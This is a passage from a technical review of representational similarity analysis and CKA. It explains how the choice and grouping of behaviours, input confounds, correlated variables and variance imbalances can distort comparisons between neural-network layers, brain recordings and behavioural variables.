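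Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend rank correlations when a model predicts only the order of the distances, and whitened measures when it predicts their relative sizes. They also recommend cross-validated distances whenever the errors may be unequal or correlated. Speed and posture usually predict only an order, so when behaviours differ in how often they occur, a sensible default is to use crossnobis distances with a rank correlation that handles ties fairly, such as ρ_a. The whitened unbiased cosine is better for comparing two layers, since each layer supplies actual distances.

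If a behaviour occurs only once, the analyst has no independent occurrences to divide, and an ordinary distance may have the wrong rank. No choice of statistic can correct this, so the analyst has to record the behaviour again, which for a simulated animal usually means running the simulation for longer.

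## How much depends on which behaviours are compared and how they are grouped?

Every distance measure needs a list of conditions, but a recording of movement is not already divided into them. A rat that slows from a run to a walk, sniffs and then rears passes through many intermediate states, so the analyst has to decide where one behaviour ends and the next begins. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that the natural units of continuous behaviour are "unclear and likely manifold".

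The choice and grouping of behaviours can reverse a result. In the four-behaviour example, the layer scored 0.94 for speed and −0.09 for head height. Leaving out running reduces the comparison to three behaviours and three distances, and the scores become 0.50 for speed and 0.87 for head height. Merging walking and running into "travelling" instead, with equal weight for each, gives 0.87 for speed and 0.50 for head height. The scores change because running was the only behaviour in which unit 1 was strongly active, so most of the evidence for speed came from the pairs that included running. Three distances are far too few for a real study, but the same problem can occur in larger comparisons.

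### What can serve as a condition?

Conditions are easiest to interpret when they are named behaviours. Varin, Cornil and colleagues (2023), in *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons*, sorted the movements of mice exploring an open box into 12 behaviours, such as rearing, grooming and turning left while standing still. Software tracked eight points on each mouse, an algorithm grouped similar video frames, and the researchers assigned each group to a behaviour by hand. To check the labels, four experienced annotators watched 2,000 short clips twice. They disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier labels. They tended to confuse grooming, immobility and sniffing while stationary, which are hard to distinguish in overhead video.

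Naming behaviours also divides continuous quantities into categories. In this study, "fast locomotion" begins at about 15 cm/s. Five of the 12 behaviours are kinds of locomotion, while grooming is a single behaviour, however many movements it contains. Merging the five would leave 8 behaviours and reduce the number of pairwise distances from 66 to 28.

Clustering can group behaviours without naming them first. In *The Spatiotemporal Organization of the Striatum Encodes Action Space*, Klaus, Martins and colleagues (2017) cut recordings of mice into 300-millisecond segments and used an algorithm to group them by acceleration, body tilt and rotation. Some clusters matched familiar behaviours such as rearing or a left turn, and others were hard to describe in words. The analyst still chooses the measurements that define similarity, and usually the number of clusters.

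Researchers can also treat each time window as its own condition, without grouping windows. The window's length then determines what the analysis can detect. The virtual rat gallops at 4–5 strides per second, so a 300-millisecond window contains more than a whole stride, and averaging over it removes most of the difference between the start of a stride and its end. A 20-millisecond window preserves that difference but turns a two-second rear into 100 conditions.

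Comparing single frames avoids averaging. As Khaous and Wisniewski point out, the analyst then has no grouping decision to make, but still has to choose which frames to include. The number of distances grows quickly, and 10,000 frames make almost 50 million pairs, many of them between neighbouring frames that are nearly identical. Behaviours the animal performs often also carry more weight, because they appear in more pairs. If a rat runs in 60% of the frames and rears in 1%, then 36% of the pairs compare running with running, and only 1.2% compare running with rearing.

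### What grouping does to the RDM

After clustering, every cluster has equal weight, whether it contains 30 moments or 3,000. Fifty clusters give 1,225 pairwise distances. If 30 of the clusters are kinds of running and one is rearing, 435 distances compare one kind of running with another and only 49 involve rearing. The score will probably depend more on how the layer distinguishes kinds of running than on how it distinguishes rearing from other behaviours.

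Giving each behaviour equal weight is reasonable when studying the animal's whole repertoire, because a rare escape jump may matter as much as an hour of walking. It is less suitable for describing what a layer does most of the time. It also gives the noisy average of a rare behaviour as much influence as the precise average of a common one. If a rat seldom rears, for example, noise in the average for rearing can make a layer seem to track head height.

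The same recording gives a different layer RDM for each way of grouping the behaviour, because averaging within clusters changes which units contribute to the distances. Suppose a unit swings between +1 and −1 with every stride and stays at 0 during grooming. If all running falls into one cluster, the unit's average is 0 in both behaviours, and it adds nothing to the distance between them. If the clusters separate phases of the stride, its average is near +1 in one cluster and near −1 in another, and it adds a lot to the distance between those two.

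More clusters mean less variation within each one, but also fewer moments to average. The number of clusters also shifts the level of CKA. If a layer has p units, a feature set has q quantities, and all of them are independent random numbers with equal variance, linear CKA over n conditions comes out at roughly

√[pq / ((p + n)(q + n))]

With 128 units, 30 quantities and 50 conditions, an unrelated layer and feature set score about 0.52 by chance. With only 20 conditions, they score about 0.72. In real data, a few directions usually hold most of the variance, so the chance level is lower. An analyst can estimate it by shuffling the rows of one table many times and recomputing the score each time.

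### Separate partitions in the virtual rodent study

Merel and colleagues clustered each of their eight feature sets separately. To score a layer for forces, they grouped moments with similar forces into 50 clusters, then averaged the forces and the layer's activity within each cluster. To score it for posture, they grouped moments by posture instead and averaged posture and activity within each of those 50 clusters. Changing the variable therefore also changed the averaged layer activity it was compared with. They do not discuss how this affects a ranking of variables, but the effects follow from the design.

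The variance of any quantity is the sum of its variance between clusters and its variance within them, and averaging each cluster keeps only the first. K-means searches for the grouping with the least within-cluster variance in the features it is given, so the averages preserve differences in those features as well as 50 groups can. The grouping is not chosen to preserve any other differences. Clustering on posture therefore keeps the part of a layer's activity that varies with posture and averages away much of the rest, and clustering on forces does the same for forces.

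A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a rat spends equal time in nine kinds of moment, with every combination of three speeds (0, 1 and 2) and three head heights (0, 1 and 2). A layer has two units. Unit 1 equals the speed, and unit 2 is three times the head height, so head height accounts for 90% of the layer's variance. The CKA scores are:

| Partition | Speed | Head height |
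|---|---|---|
| Three clusters, by speed | 1.00 | Undefined |
| Three clusters, by head height | Undefined | 1.00 |
| All nine combinations | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Each speed cluster contains all three head heights equally often, so unit 2 averages 3 in every cluster and the clusters differ only in speed. The score for head height is undefined in this grouping because the average height is the same in every cluster. An analyst who partitioned the behaviours separately by speed and by head height would report a perfect score for both variables and conclude that the layer tracks them equally, even though head height clearly dominates when the nine combinations are used as conditions.

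The distortion must be smaller in the virtual rodent, because posture, speed and force are correlated and 50 clusters divide behaviour more finely than three. Its size is unknown and probably differs between feature sets, so ranking variables by these scores is unsafe. Comparing layers on one feature set is safer.

The layers matched posture better than forces. A partition based on forces should have raised the score for forces, which makes the low score more convincing. But such a partition could also lower the score, and either effect could be the larger one. The score could fall because the virtual rodent's motor commands contain a random element. If a command sets a target angle, randomness in the target changes the force at once and the posture only gradually, as the joint moves. Clusters based on forces may therefore group moments partly by chance, and the layer's activity cannot reflect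 a random draw that happens after it.

Larger feature sets also score higher by chance. By the formula above, a random set of 60 quantities scores about 0.63 against 128 random units over 50 conditions, compared with 0.52 for a set of 30. If the 60 "behavioural features" score higher than the 30 posture features, some of the difference could come from size alone.

One remedy is to use the same partition for every variable, as Aldarondo and colleagues did. But a shared partition can still favour some variables over others. Theirs came from measurements of movement, so it probably preserves differences in movement better than differences in force.

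A more thorough remedy is to score every variable under every partition. With eight of each, this gives 64 scores per layer. The published design uses only the eight in which the partition and the variable match. If posture outscores forces under all eight partitions, including the one based on forces, the ranking does not depend on the grouping. If each variable scores highest only under its own partition, the scores do not support a ranking. The recordings already contain everything needed, so this requires little more than computing time. Each score should still be compared with its own shuffled baseline, because the feature sets differ in size even when the partition is shared.

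The comparison across tasks is more reliable than the ranking of variables. It used only the clusters that two tasks shared, and the slow partition probably had fewer of these because slow movements differed more between tasks. Having fewer conditions tends to raise CKA, which would have made the slow features look more consistent, yet the policy layers were most consistent for the fast features.

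### Vowels as a test case

Showing that a choice of conditions makes a result wrong, rather than just different, requires knowing the right answer in advance. Khaous and Wisniewski found such a case in vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, reflect how high and how far back the tongue is. Standard software measures them from the sound, and their values place each vowel on a two-dimensional map. The distances on this map do not depend on any of the networks being compared. The map has measurement errors, but the distances were nearly the same when Khaous and Wisniewski computed them from separate halves of the recordings.

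The study used recordings in 15 languages, with 5 to 28 vowel categories each, to test how well 27 representations reproduced the map. These included eight trained speech and audio models, nine untrained networks, four audio compression models and three standard descriptions of the sound spectrum that involve no learning. A typical question was whether a trained model reproduces the map better than a spectral description does.

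For English, which has 28 categories in their data, they drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes and measured the gap between one trained speech model and one spectral description:

| Vowels in the set | Average gap | Standard deviation across sets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | (only one set) |

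The average gap hardly depends on how many vowels are in the set, but the gap in any one comparison depends heavily on which vowels are chosen. If two analysts each picked five vowels at random, their gaps would differ by 0.146 on average, while the gap they are trying to measure is 0.0545. Many such analysts would find the spectral description ahead.

The number of conditions matters, even though it has almost no effect on the average over many sets. An analyst normally has only one set, and the standard deviation shows how far that set may be from the average. It falls from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with 20. Part of this fall occurs because any two sets of 20 from the same 28 vowels must share at least 12.

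Random sets may be less sensible than those a phonetician would choose, so Khaous and Wisniewski kept only sets whose vowels were spread out about as widely as those of real languages. With five vowels, this reduced the standard deviation to 0.113, still twice the gap. They also tried to predict the gap from four statistics describing how well a set covers the map, but these explained only about 10% of its variance. They recommend that published comparisons list every category, because a summary cannot replace the list.

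Merging the 28 English vowels into 12 categories raised scores by 0.077 on average. The six weakest representations gained 0.123 and the six strongest only 0.028. A strong speech model's lead over untrained copies of itself fell from 0.317 to 0.224. If movement data behave similarly, a trained network would score closer to an untrained one with a coarse list of behaviours, such as "travelling, rearing, grooming", than with a finer list.

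Khaous and Wisniewski also varied which recordings to include. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their formants are hard to measure. The spectral description was ahead only in Polish, and raising the minimum vowel duration from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank that lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the filter would matter most in Russian, where it removes the most vowels, but its effect there ranked fourth. How much the filter distorted the mix of categories did not predict how much it changed the comparison, so the only reliable check was to repeat the analysis with different thresholds.

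Studies of movement use similar filters. Varin and colleagues removed episodes shorter than 100 milliseconds and left a behaviour out of their similarity analysis if they had less than 5 seconds of it. Both rules are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they also remove brief movements that may be important for control.

### Which conclusions held up?

The title *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* overstates the paper's results on rankings. When 27 representations were ranked using two random sets of 14 English vowels, the two rankings correlated at 0.93, or at 0.84 among the 16 trained and spectral representations, which are harder to separate. Replacing RSA with another similarity measure changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.64. The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure only with sets of five vowels, where the correlations were 0.54 and 0.31.

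Rankings of languages were less stable. Changing the distance measure or the minimum duration produced rankings that correlated with the originals at between 0.43 and 0.79, depending on the change and on whether languages were ranked by overall score or by the gap between models. Within a language, all models are tested on the same vowels, but the vowels differ between languages, so a ranking of languages compares scores based on different conditions. The virtual rodent study has a similar problem, because all layers are tested on the same clusters within a feature set, but the clusters differ between feature sets.

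Khaous and Wisniewski note that their results on choosing and merging categories come from English alone, and that the effect sizes apply to vowels in speech. They did not test how normalising the networks' activity affects the results. There is no reason to expect a gap of the same size between two layers of a network that controls a body. But there too, no distance measure can correct a choice made before the RDM is built.

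A simulated animal would allow a similar test. An analyst could build an artificial layer from known amounts of speed, posture and force, give it the same recording, and see under which groupings of behaviours the analysis ranks the three correctly. This would measure the distortion caused by grouping directly, without assuming anything about the trained network.

### Picking the best layer

A network has many layers, but a spectral description or a measured variable has only one version. If the analyst reports each network at its best layer, the network's score is the highest of many, which gives it an advantage that grows with the number of layers.

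Khaous and Wisniewski compared selecting the best layer with a rule that takes every network at the same relative depth. They report that none of 32 paired comparisons held up under the fixed-depth rule. They also report that in speech no baseline came close to a trained model under either rule, so the result does not mean that the trained models lost all 32 comparisons. Their estimate that selecting the best layer accounted for 46% of the typical margin is more informative, but it depends on the depth chosen for the comparison, which was only 5% of the way through the network and so close to the input. They present the rule as one way to estimate the advantage, not as a way to remove it.

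The effect was stronger with images of simple shapes, for which the correct geometry is known exactly because a program generated them. When the best layer was used for each network, an unlearned description was competitive with a trained vision model in one of 12 comparisons. When layers were matched by depth, this happened in five, and the raw pixels scored higher than all three trained models.

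The same advantage can arise when a network with several layers is compared with joint angles or forces as an explanation for neural recordings. It also affects statements such as "posture is best represented in layer 3" if the analyst scored ten layers and reported only the highest score. Reporting the scores for every layer avoids most of the problem. If a single layer is needed, the analyst can choose it using one part of the recording and score it on another.

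### Two studies of the striatum that disagreed

Klaus and colleagues and Varin and colleagues asked nearly the same question about real movement and reached different answers. Both teams recorded neurons in the striatum of freely moving mice in an open box. Striatal neurons send signals through a direct pathway, which broadly promotes movement, or an indirect pathway, which broadly suppresses it. Both teams used a Spearman correlation, as in RSA, to compare distances between behaviours with distances between the neurons' activity patterns.

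| | Klaus and colleagues | Varin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Clusters found within each session | The same 12 behaviours throughout |
| Description of behaviour | Acceleration, body tilt, rotation | Six measures of speed, turning and body shape |
| Distance between neural patterns | Cross-validated Euclidean | Euclidean, after scaling each pattern to length 1 |
| Time in the box | 10–15 minutes | 30 minutes |
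| Match between behaviour and neurons | Similar in both pathways | Closer in the direct pathway |

Klaus and colleagues checked whether the match only reflected the difference between moving and resting. It persisted when they kept only the clusters with relatively rapid movement, and when they described the behaviour with different movement measurements. Differences in overall acceleration alone gave small and mostly non-significant correlations. These checks support the claim that both pathways reflect similarities between actions, but they were not designed to detect a difference between the pathways.

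Varin and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement. The difference between the pathways remained when they changed the measure of neural similarity, but they found no difference when they shortened the recordings to 10 minutes or less. They suggest that longer recordings sample the same behaviour in more varied circumstances, and that indirect-pathway neurons respond less consistently across those circumstances.

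This is the best available clue, since they kept their 12 behaviours while changing the recording length. However, it does not isolate the effect of length. A shorter recording gives noisier averages, which makes any difference harder to detect. It can also remove behaviours from the analysis, which excludes any that occur for less than 5 seconds. The mix of behaviours changes too, since the mice moved around more at the beginning of a session.

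Noise alone could also make the match look weaker in the indirect pathway, whose neurons were less active on average. A linear classifier distinguished pairs of behaviours equally well from either pathway, with about 82% accuracy, which counts against a simple version of this explanation. But the classifier used half-second stretches of activity, while the distances came from averages over the whole session, so the two results need not agree.

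Neither team tried the other's way of grouping behaviours. Applying the clustering of Klaus and colleagues to the 30-minute recordings would show whether the difference between the pathways depends on the 12 named behaviours. If the difference disappeared, the grouping would be at least part of the explanation. If it remained, the length of the recordings would be the more likely cause.

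## Can a layer score high for a variable it does not represent?

A layer can score high for a variable it does not represent if that variable orders the conditions in much the same way as one it does represent. A rat that moves faster usually takes more strides per second, swings its joints faster and pushes harder against the ground. Two behaviours that differ a lot in speed therefore also tend to differ a lot in stride frequency, joint speed and force. A layer that represents any one of these variables will partly match the RDMs of the others.

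Suppose a rat has these averages for four behaviours:

| | Rest | Walk | Trot | Gallop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (cm/s) | 0 | 10 | 24 | 40 |
| Strides per second | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

The RDMs for speed and stride frequency have a Spearman correlation of 0.77. A layer with a single unit whose activation equals the stride frequency therefore scores 1.00 for stride frequency and 0.77 for speed, although speed plays no part in its activity.

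The correlation between the variables also sets a minimum for the misleading score. If the layer scores a for the variable it follows, and the two variable RDMs correlate at b, its score for the other variable is at least

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

When a and b are both 0.9, that minimum is 0.62.

In these four behaviours, one could decode the speed from the unit because each stride frequency corresponds to one speed. This does not show that the layer would still track speed if the rat took shorter, quicker steps.

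### Systems that work differently but match

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using systems whose workings they knew. They call it the mimic effect when systems that use different features get a high score, and the modulation effect when the score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli.

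Their simplest case described each object by two numbers. One system treated objects as alike if they were close together, and the other if they lay in the same direction from the origin. With birds and bicycles clustered around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the two systems' similarity tables were highly correlated. For the same two systems, the correlation was low with dogs and airplanes clustered around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 apart in both data sets, but the angle between them is 76° in the first and 0° in the second.

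The researchers then trained a standard image-recognition network, VGG-16, on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies learned to rely on the pixel alone. They classified the marked images perfectly and were near chance on unmarked ones, while the ordinary network ignored the pixel.

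The pixels' positions determined the RSA score. In one version, a search algorithm placed the pixels so that the distances between them correlated at over 0.90 with the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On marked images, a copy trained this way matched the ordinary network about as well as a second ordinary network did. Copies trained with uncorrelated or negatively correlated positions scored much lower, and all the copies scored low on unmarked images.

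Two further experiments compared such networks with inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a brain area that responds to objects:

| Compared with | Images | How the researchers placed the marker | Score on marked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT neurons of two macaques | 3,200 in 8 categories | By search, to match the distances between categories in the neurons | As high as a normally trained network (p = 0.38 for the difference) |
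| Human IT | 910 in 6 categories | By hand, following the category hierarchy | As high as a normally trained network (p = 0.65) |

The p-values come from the supplement to an earlier version, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*. The macaque comparison used a patch of 5 × 5 pixels because the networks learned poorly from a single pixel with so few images. It averaged the distances within each category pair, which left only 28 values. When the researchers used all 3,200 images separately, the patch-based network scored even higher than the normally trained one.

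The human experiment is the more worrying of the two because the researchers did not fit the pixel positions to any brain data. They only put the markers for animate things closer to each other than to the markers for inanimate things, and the markers for faces closer to each other than to the markers for bodies. Random positions gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could therefore produce a similar match. Behaviour is also hierarchical. Running and trotting resemble each other more than either resembles grooming, in speed, posture, force and probably in what the animal sees.

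### Do better stimuli and model comparison solve it?

One reply is that the mistake is interpreting a single score on its own. Researchers can test more varied stimuli and compare several models. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* provides methods for checking whether a model comparison generalises to new subjects and conditions.

Generalising to new conditions helps with the modulation effect, because it shows how much a result depends on the particular conditions sampled. It doesn't remove a confound that is present throughout the population of conditions, and more data would only make the misleading score more precise. Every new marked photograph still contains the pixel, and speed and stride frequency still rise together in every new recording of an ordinary run.

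Comparing models helps if someone has thought of the right alternative and it makes a different prediction. A researcher who compared RDMs for animacy, colour and shape would not have found the pixel. Even if the researcher had included an RDM for pixel position, the comparison could not have separated it from a category RDM that ordered the images the same way. Dujmović and colleagues accept RSA as a tool for comparing clearly defined hypotheses, but they object to inferring a shared mechanism when the target RDM comes from a complex system such as a brain. Grujičić (2024) argues similarly in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA does not determine whether a deep convolutional network shows how object recognition actually works.

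The experiments show that such confounds can produce high scores. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove confounds produced the published scores. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue that image sets in current use probably contain such confounds, and call for studies that manipulate the images to remove them.

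The reply is stronger for movement than for photographs. Nobody has a complete list of the many features of a photograph that might matter, whereas an experimenter can record the full state of a simulated body and change much of it. But the network also receives a camera image and retains information from earlier moments, so the body variables do not cover everything a layer might track.

### Similarity inherited from the input

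The network's input is always a confound. If two inputs are nearly the same, the early layers will usually give them similar activity patterns, whatever the weights. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues measured this effect in the first layer of image networks, using 20 photographs. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA similarity between these two was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it trained further on similar images, although the second pair should have much more in common.

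Their correction subtracts the part of a layer's similarity table that the input's table predicts. If K is the layer's table and K₀ the input's, the corrected table is

dK = K − αK₀, with α = Σ KᵢⱼK₀ᵢⱼ / Σ K₀ᵢⱼ²

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The analyst does this for both networks and then compares the corrected tables. For CKA, the corrected table must first lose its negative eigenvalues, because CKA needs a table that inner products could have produced. For RSA, K and K₀ hold Euclidean distances, and the analyst correlates the remainders by rank. In the 20-photograph example, the correction lowered the score of the random pair from 0.99 to 0.43 and that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order.

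In a larger test, Cui and colleagues checked how often a pair of networks trained on two sets of photographs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. Averaged over the blocks of layers, the correction raised this proportion from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for RSA. All the improvement was in the first half of the network, and no method could separate the pairs in the later blocks. The correction hardly helped predict which networks would have similar accuracy on distorted images, raising the average rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

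The correction assumes that the input's similarities contribute linearly to the layer's, which is less plausible after many nonlinear layers. The formula also has no constant term, and because distances are all positive, the remainders after the subtraction can still correlate with the input distances. Including a constant, as an ordinary partial correlation does, removes that correlation.

Removing the input's similarities also does not make RSA a measure of what networks do. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe the converse error, where networks that do the same job have different RDMs. In their example, four units with preferred angles 90° apart encode a position on a circle, such as the phase of a stride. Rotating all four preferred angles together leaves the position just as easy to recover, but the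 similarity between two positions a quarter-circle apart varies between 0 and 0.5. The correction by Cui and colleagues subtracts the same table whatever the rotation, so the difference remains.

### Posture goes in, so posture comes out

The virtual rodent's body senses feed directly into its policy and include many of the quantities that Merel and colleagues later looked for, such as joint angles and joint speeds. A policy layer could therefore match the posture RDM without having learned anything about posture.

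The same concern applies to their finding that layers matched posture and behavioural features better than forces. The inputs include joint angles but not actuator forces, apart from what touch sensors in the paws convey, so a layer that merely passed on its input would show the same ranking. Position control could also explain the ranking, because the commands themselves resemble postures, and both explanations could be true.

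A layer that inherits its match to posture from the input still carries information about posture, and the network may well need it there. But the score doesn't support the claim that training built a representation of posture, or that the layer organises movement by posture. Either claim requires a higher score than the input alone would give.

One baseline is the RDM of the network's input. The analyst treats the full list of sensory inputs as a layer, averages it over the same conditions, and scores it against each variable. If the input scores 0.80 for posture and a policy layer scores 0.75, the layer has not brought the geometry any closer to posture. The baseline should use the inputs as the network receives them, after any rescaling, because units of measurement affect the scores here as they did for posture sets.

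The other baseline is an untrained copy of the network, which Sandbrink and colleagues also used. If the network controls a body, the analyst must replay the trained animal's recorded input through the untrained copy. If the untrained copy controlled the body itself, it would produce twitches and falls rather than running and rearing, so the two networks would be compared under different conditions. Several random copies are better than one, and their weights should have the scale used at the start of training, because that scale affects how long recurrent layers retain earlier input.

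An untrained network and a simple description of the input can give very different baselines. For the vowels studied by Khaous and Wisniewski, trained models scored 0.90, untrained ones 0.50, and unlearned descriptions of the sound spectrum 0.85. Most of the vowel geometry was available from simple signal processing, and random weights had lost some of it. A trained network that only avoided this loss would beat its untrained copy by a wide margin. A claim that training created a match therefore needs a score above both the untrained copy and the best simple description of the input.

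Requiring a layer to score higher than the input is too strict a test for other questions. If training taught a layer to keep the posture information and discard the camera image, subtracting the input's posture similarities would remove what the layer had learned. Cui and colleagues similarly note that the input's similarities can be of interest in neuroscience, in which case the analyst shouldn't remove them.

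### Partial correlation and its limits

When two variables compete, the usual remedy is a partial correlation between RDMs. It measures how well the layer's distances agree with those for speed after removing what stride frequency predicts about both. With L for the layer, S for speed and F for stride frequency,

ρ(L,S | F) = (ρ_LS − ρ_LF × ρ_SF) / √[(1 − ρ_LF²)(1 − ρ_SF²)]

If the layer matches stride frequency perfectly, the formula divides zero by zero, since nothing is left for speed to explain. Real averages contain some error. Suppose two recordings of the unit that follows stride frequency give slightly different averages, none of them more than 0.1 from the true value:

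| | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at rest, walk, trot, gallop | 0, 1.6, 3.0, 4.3 | 0, 1.5, 2.8, 4.4 |
| Score for stride frequency | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Score for speed | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Partial score for speed | −0.06 | 0.88 |

For recording A, the calculation is

(0.714 − 0.943 × 0.771) / √[(1 − 0.943²)(1 − 0.771²)] = −0.013/0.212 ≈ −0.06

This is the right answer, because the unit does not follow speed, but recording B gives 0.88 for the same unit. Tiny errors change the order of a few nearly equal distances. The partial correlation depends on that order because, once the analyst removes what the two variables share, little is left besides error.

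The example is extreme because it uses only six distances, and more conditions would make the result more stable. But the problem gets worse as the variables become more alike. In a regression with two predictors that correlate at r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That factor is 2.5 at r = 0.77, about 10 at 0.95 and about 50 at 0.99.

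Variance partitioning uses the same information to divide up the variation in the layer's distances. The analyst fits three regressions, one on the speed RDM, one on the stride-frequency RDM and one on both, and notes the share of variance R² that each explains. Then

Speed alone = R²(both) − R²(frequency)

Frequency alone = R²(both) − R²(speed)

Shared = R²(speed) + R²(frequency) − R²(both)

Applied to the ranks in the example, this gives:

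| Share of variance | Recording A | Recording B |
|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Stride frequency alone | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Shared | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The large shared part shows the difficulty more clearly than a single partial correlation would. In both recordings, more than half of the variance could belong to either variable. No further calculation on these four behaviours can divide it, so splitting it equally or giving it to the variable with the higher score would be a guess. The shared part isn't a true proportion, because it can be negative when the variables together explain more than the sum of what each explains separately.

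Squared Euclidean distances suit this method better than ranks if the layer combines the variables, because ranks do not add up in the way squared distances do. When a layer encodes speed and stride frequency along directions at right angles in its activity space, its squared distances are a weighted sum of the squared differences in each variable. A linear regression can then recover the weights exactly, unless the two sets of squared differences are proportional.

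Both methods control only for the variables in the analysis, and only as well as the analyst has measured them. If a poor footfall detector is used to measure stride frequency, some of the effect of stride frequency is wrongly attributed to speed. The same happens if the layer's relationship to stride frequency follows a curve that the regression does not fit. The physical meaning of a partial score can also be unclear. Posture and its changes over time largely determine the forces on a given body through the laws of motion, so "force with kinematics held constant" may consist mostly of contact with the ground and measurement error.

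### Choosing behaviours that separate the variables

A better solution is to break the correlation before building the RDMs. The rat in the example could also scramble up a steep slope with short, quick steps, at 4 cm/s and 4.0 strides per second. Scrambling is close to resting in speed but close to galloping in stride frequency. With this fifth behaviour included, the correlation between the speed and stride-frequency RDMs falls from 0.77 to −0.02, calculated over the ten pairwise distances.

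If the unit's average for scrambling is 4.0 in both recordings, recording A scores 0.99 for stride frequency and −0.03 for speed, and recording B scores 0.98 and 0.02. The partial score for speed changes from −0.06 to −0.08 in recording A and from 0.88 to 0.16 in recording B. The same small errors no longer matter much because the distances that distinguish the variables are now large.

Adding only one behaviour gives weak evidence, since scrambling may also differ from the others in posture, effort and the camera image. Separating speed from stride frequency in several ways would make it less likely that another variable explains the result. The researcher can look for suitable moments in an existing recording, such as those that match in speed but differ in stride frequency, and check the correlation between the variable RDMs before looking at any layer.

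With a simulated animal, the researcher can also change the world. A slope separates stride frequency from speed, and a load on the back separates force from posture if the rat keeps its gait. The researcher can separate posture from the network's use of it by replaying a recording and changing only the joint angles in the input. These changes should be modest, because a network that has never controlled a loaded rat or received contradictory sensory input may respond in ways that are poor evidence of how it normally controls movement. Checking that the rat still moves competently under the new conditions helps guard against this.

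## Can a layer hold and use a variable that the analysis misses?

A layer can score low for speed even if a simple readout recovers speed from it perfectly and the network relies on that information. The squared distance between activity patterns, averaged over all pairs of conditions, is twice the layer's total variance. If speed accounts for 5% of that variance, it contributes 5% of the average squared distance, so which conditions lie far apart depends mostly on other variables. This is why multiplying one unit's activity by ten could change which variable a layer seemed to track without changing what a readout could recover.

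### Computed equally well, represented unequally

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed that ordinary training produces layers that hold and use a variable the analysis misses. They trained a small four-layer network to compute two features of a list of 32 binary digits, each at a separate output. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The features were statistically independent, and the trained network computed both perfectly on new lists.

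The researchers then looked at the last layer before the outputs, where a linear readout turns each of the two features into an answer. They used regression to predict the layer's activity from each feature and recorded the share of variance it explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later article on the same work, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature around 5%.

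Given these shares, an RSA with single inputs as conditions, squared Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation could score the layer up to 0.99 for the easy feature but only about 0.10 for the hard one. An analyst would probably conclude that the layer does not represent the hard feature, although the network never gets it wrong.

The network also uses the directions that carry the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average patterns with and without a feature and added or subtracted multiples of it to or from the layer's patterns. This could flip the network's answer about that feature for every input, and it affected answers about the other feature only when the change was extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected for a feature that accounts for less variance.

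Reducing a layer to its largest principal components before the analysis can make the problem worse. The network still identified the easy feature perfectly when the researchers kept only the two largest components, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since training the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different patterns. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. This is partly arithmetic, since a binary feature present in 10% of examples has only 36% of the variance of one present in 50%.

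The bias sometimes favours the more complex feature. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard digit feature. An analyst therefore can't correct a score by assuming that complex variables are always underrepresented.

The analysis can also mislead when it compares networks. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even sums looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. Cosine distance gave much the same result. Lampinen and colleagues also report that a network trained on both features closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature but hardly resembled one trained only on the hard feature.

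### Does an RSA score reflect linear decodability?

In the virtual rodent study, Merel and colleagues interpret their scores as if the analysis could not miss a variable that a layer holds and uses. They write that the strength of the correlation "directly reflects the ability of a linear decoder" to tell the conditions apart. Something similar is true of the whole table of distances or inner products, but not of the table's correlation with a variable.

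Let G be the table of inner products between the conditions' activity patterns, divided by the number of units, and let f be the list of a variable's values, one per condition. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that, if every unit has equal and independent Gaussian noise and the readout can draw on all the units, the quality of the best linear readout of the variable depends only on

fᵀGf

For a variable with a single quantity, such as speed, the linear CKA that Merel and colleagues used can be written in the same terms. With the means removed,

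CKA = fᵀGf / (‖G‖ × fᵀf)

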